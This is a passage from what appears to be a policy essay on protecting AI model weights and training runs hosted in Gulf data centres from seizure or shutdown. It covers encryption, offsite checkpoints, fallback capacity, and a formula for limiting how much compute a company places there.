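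If a capable model has to run in the Gulf, its owner can store it encrypted and keep the keys at home. The chips still have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the security of this arrangement depends on how well the hardware protects the weights during use. The owner would at least be able to refuse to restart the model after a seizure.

A company should also avoid starting a critical training run at a site where a foreign government could stop it. If it does train in the Gulf, it can regularly save its progress and send copies abroad. If the run were stopped, the company would then lose hours or days of work instead of months, provided it had somewhere else to continue.

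Finding that place could be difficult. After the attacks, Amazon and Microsoft were exploring ways to redirect work from the Gulf to India and Singapore, and Indian companies received enquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity within a couple of weeks, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank. A developer could not count on finding a large spare cluster during a takeoff, so it should decide in advance which less urgent work at home it would suspend to free machines for the most important Gulf work.

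An owner can use the setback formula to limit how much it puts in the Gulf. If it could tolerate losing 30 days and its computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the limit would be:

*f* = 1 − 2.5^(−30 ÷ 365) ≈ 7%

The company should count its sites in all three countries together, because a single war or Chinese demand could affect them all. It should measure that combined share against its own total computing capacity, because a limit on the Gulf's share of world computing would not protect a small developer that had put half its chips there.

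Owners could also agree with the host to allow no US military work at a site. That would remove one of China's demands in advance and lower the immediate risk to the host of keeping the data centre open. It would not protect the site completely, since an enemy could still claim that it served the US military, as Iran did in Bahrain. But the Pentagon has other places to run its software, and a Gulf ruler could more easily justify a data centre with only civilian customers to Beijing.
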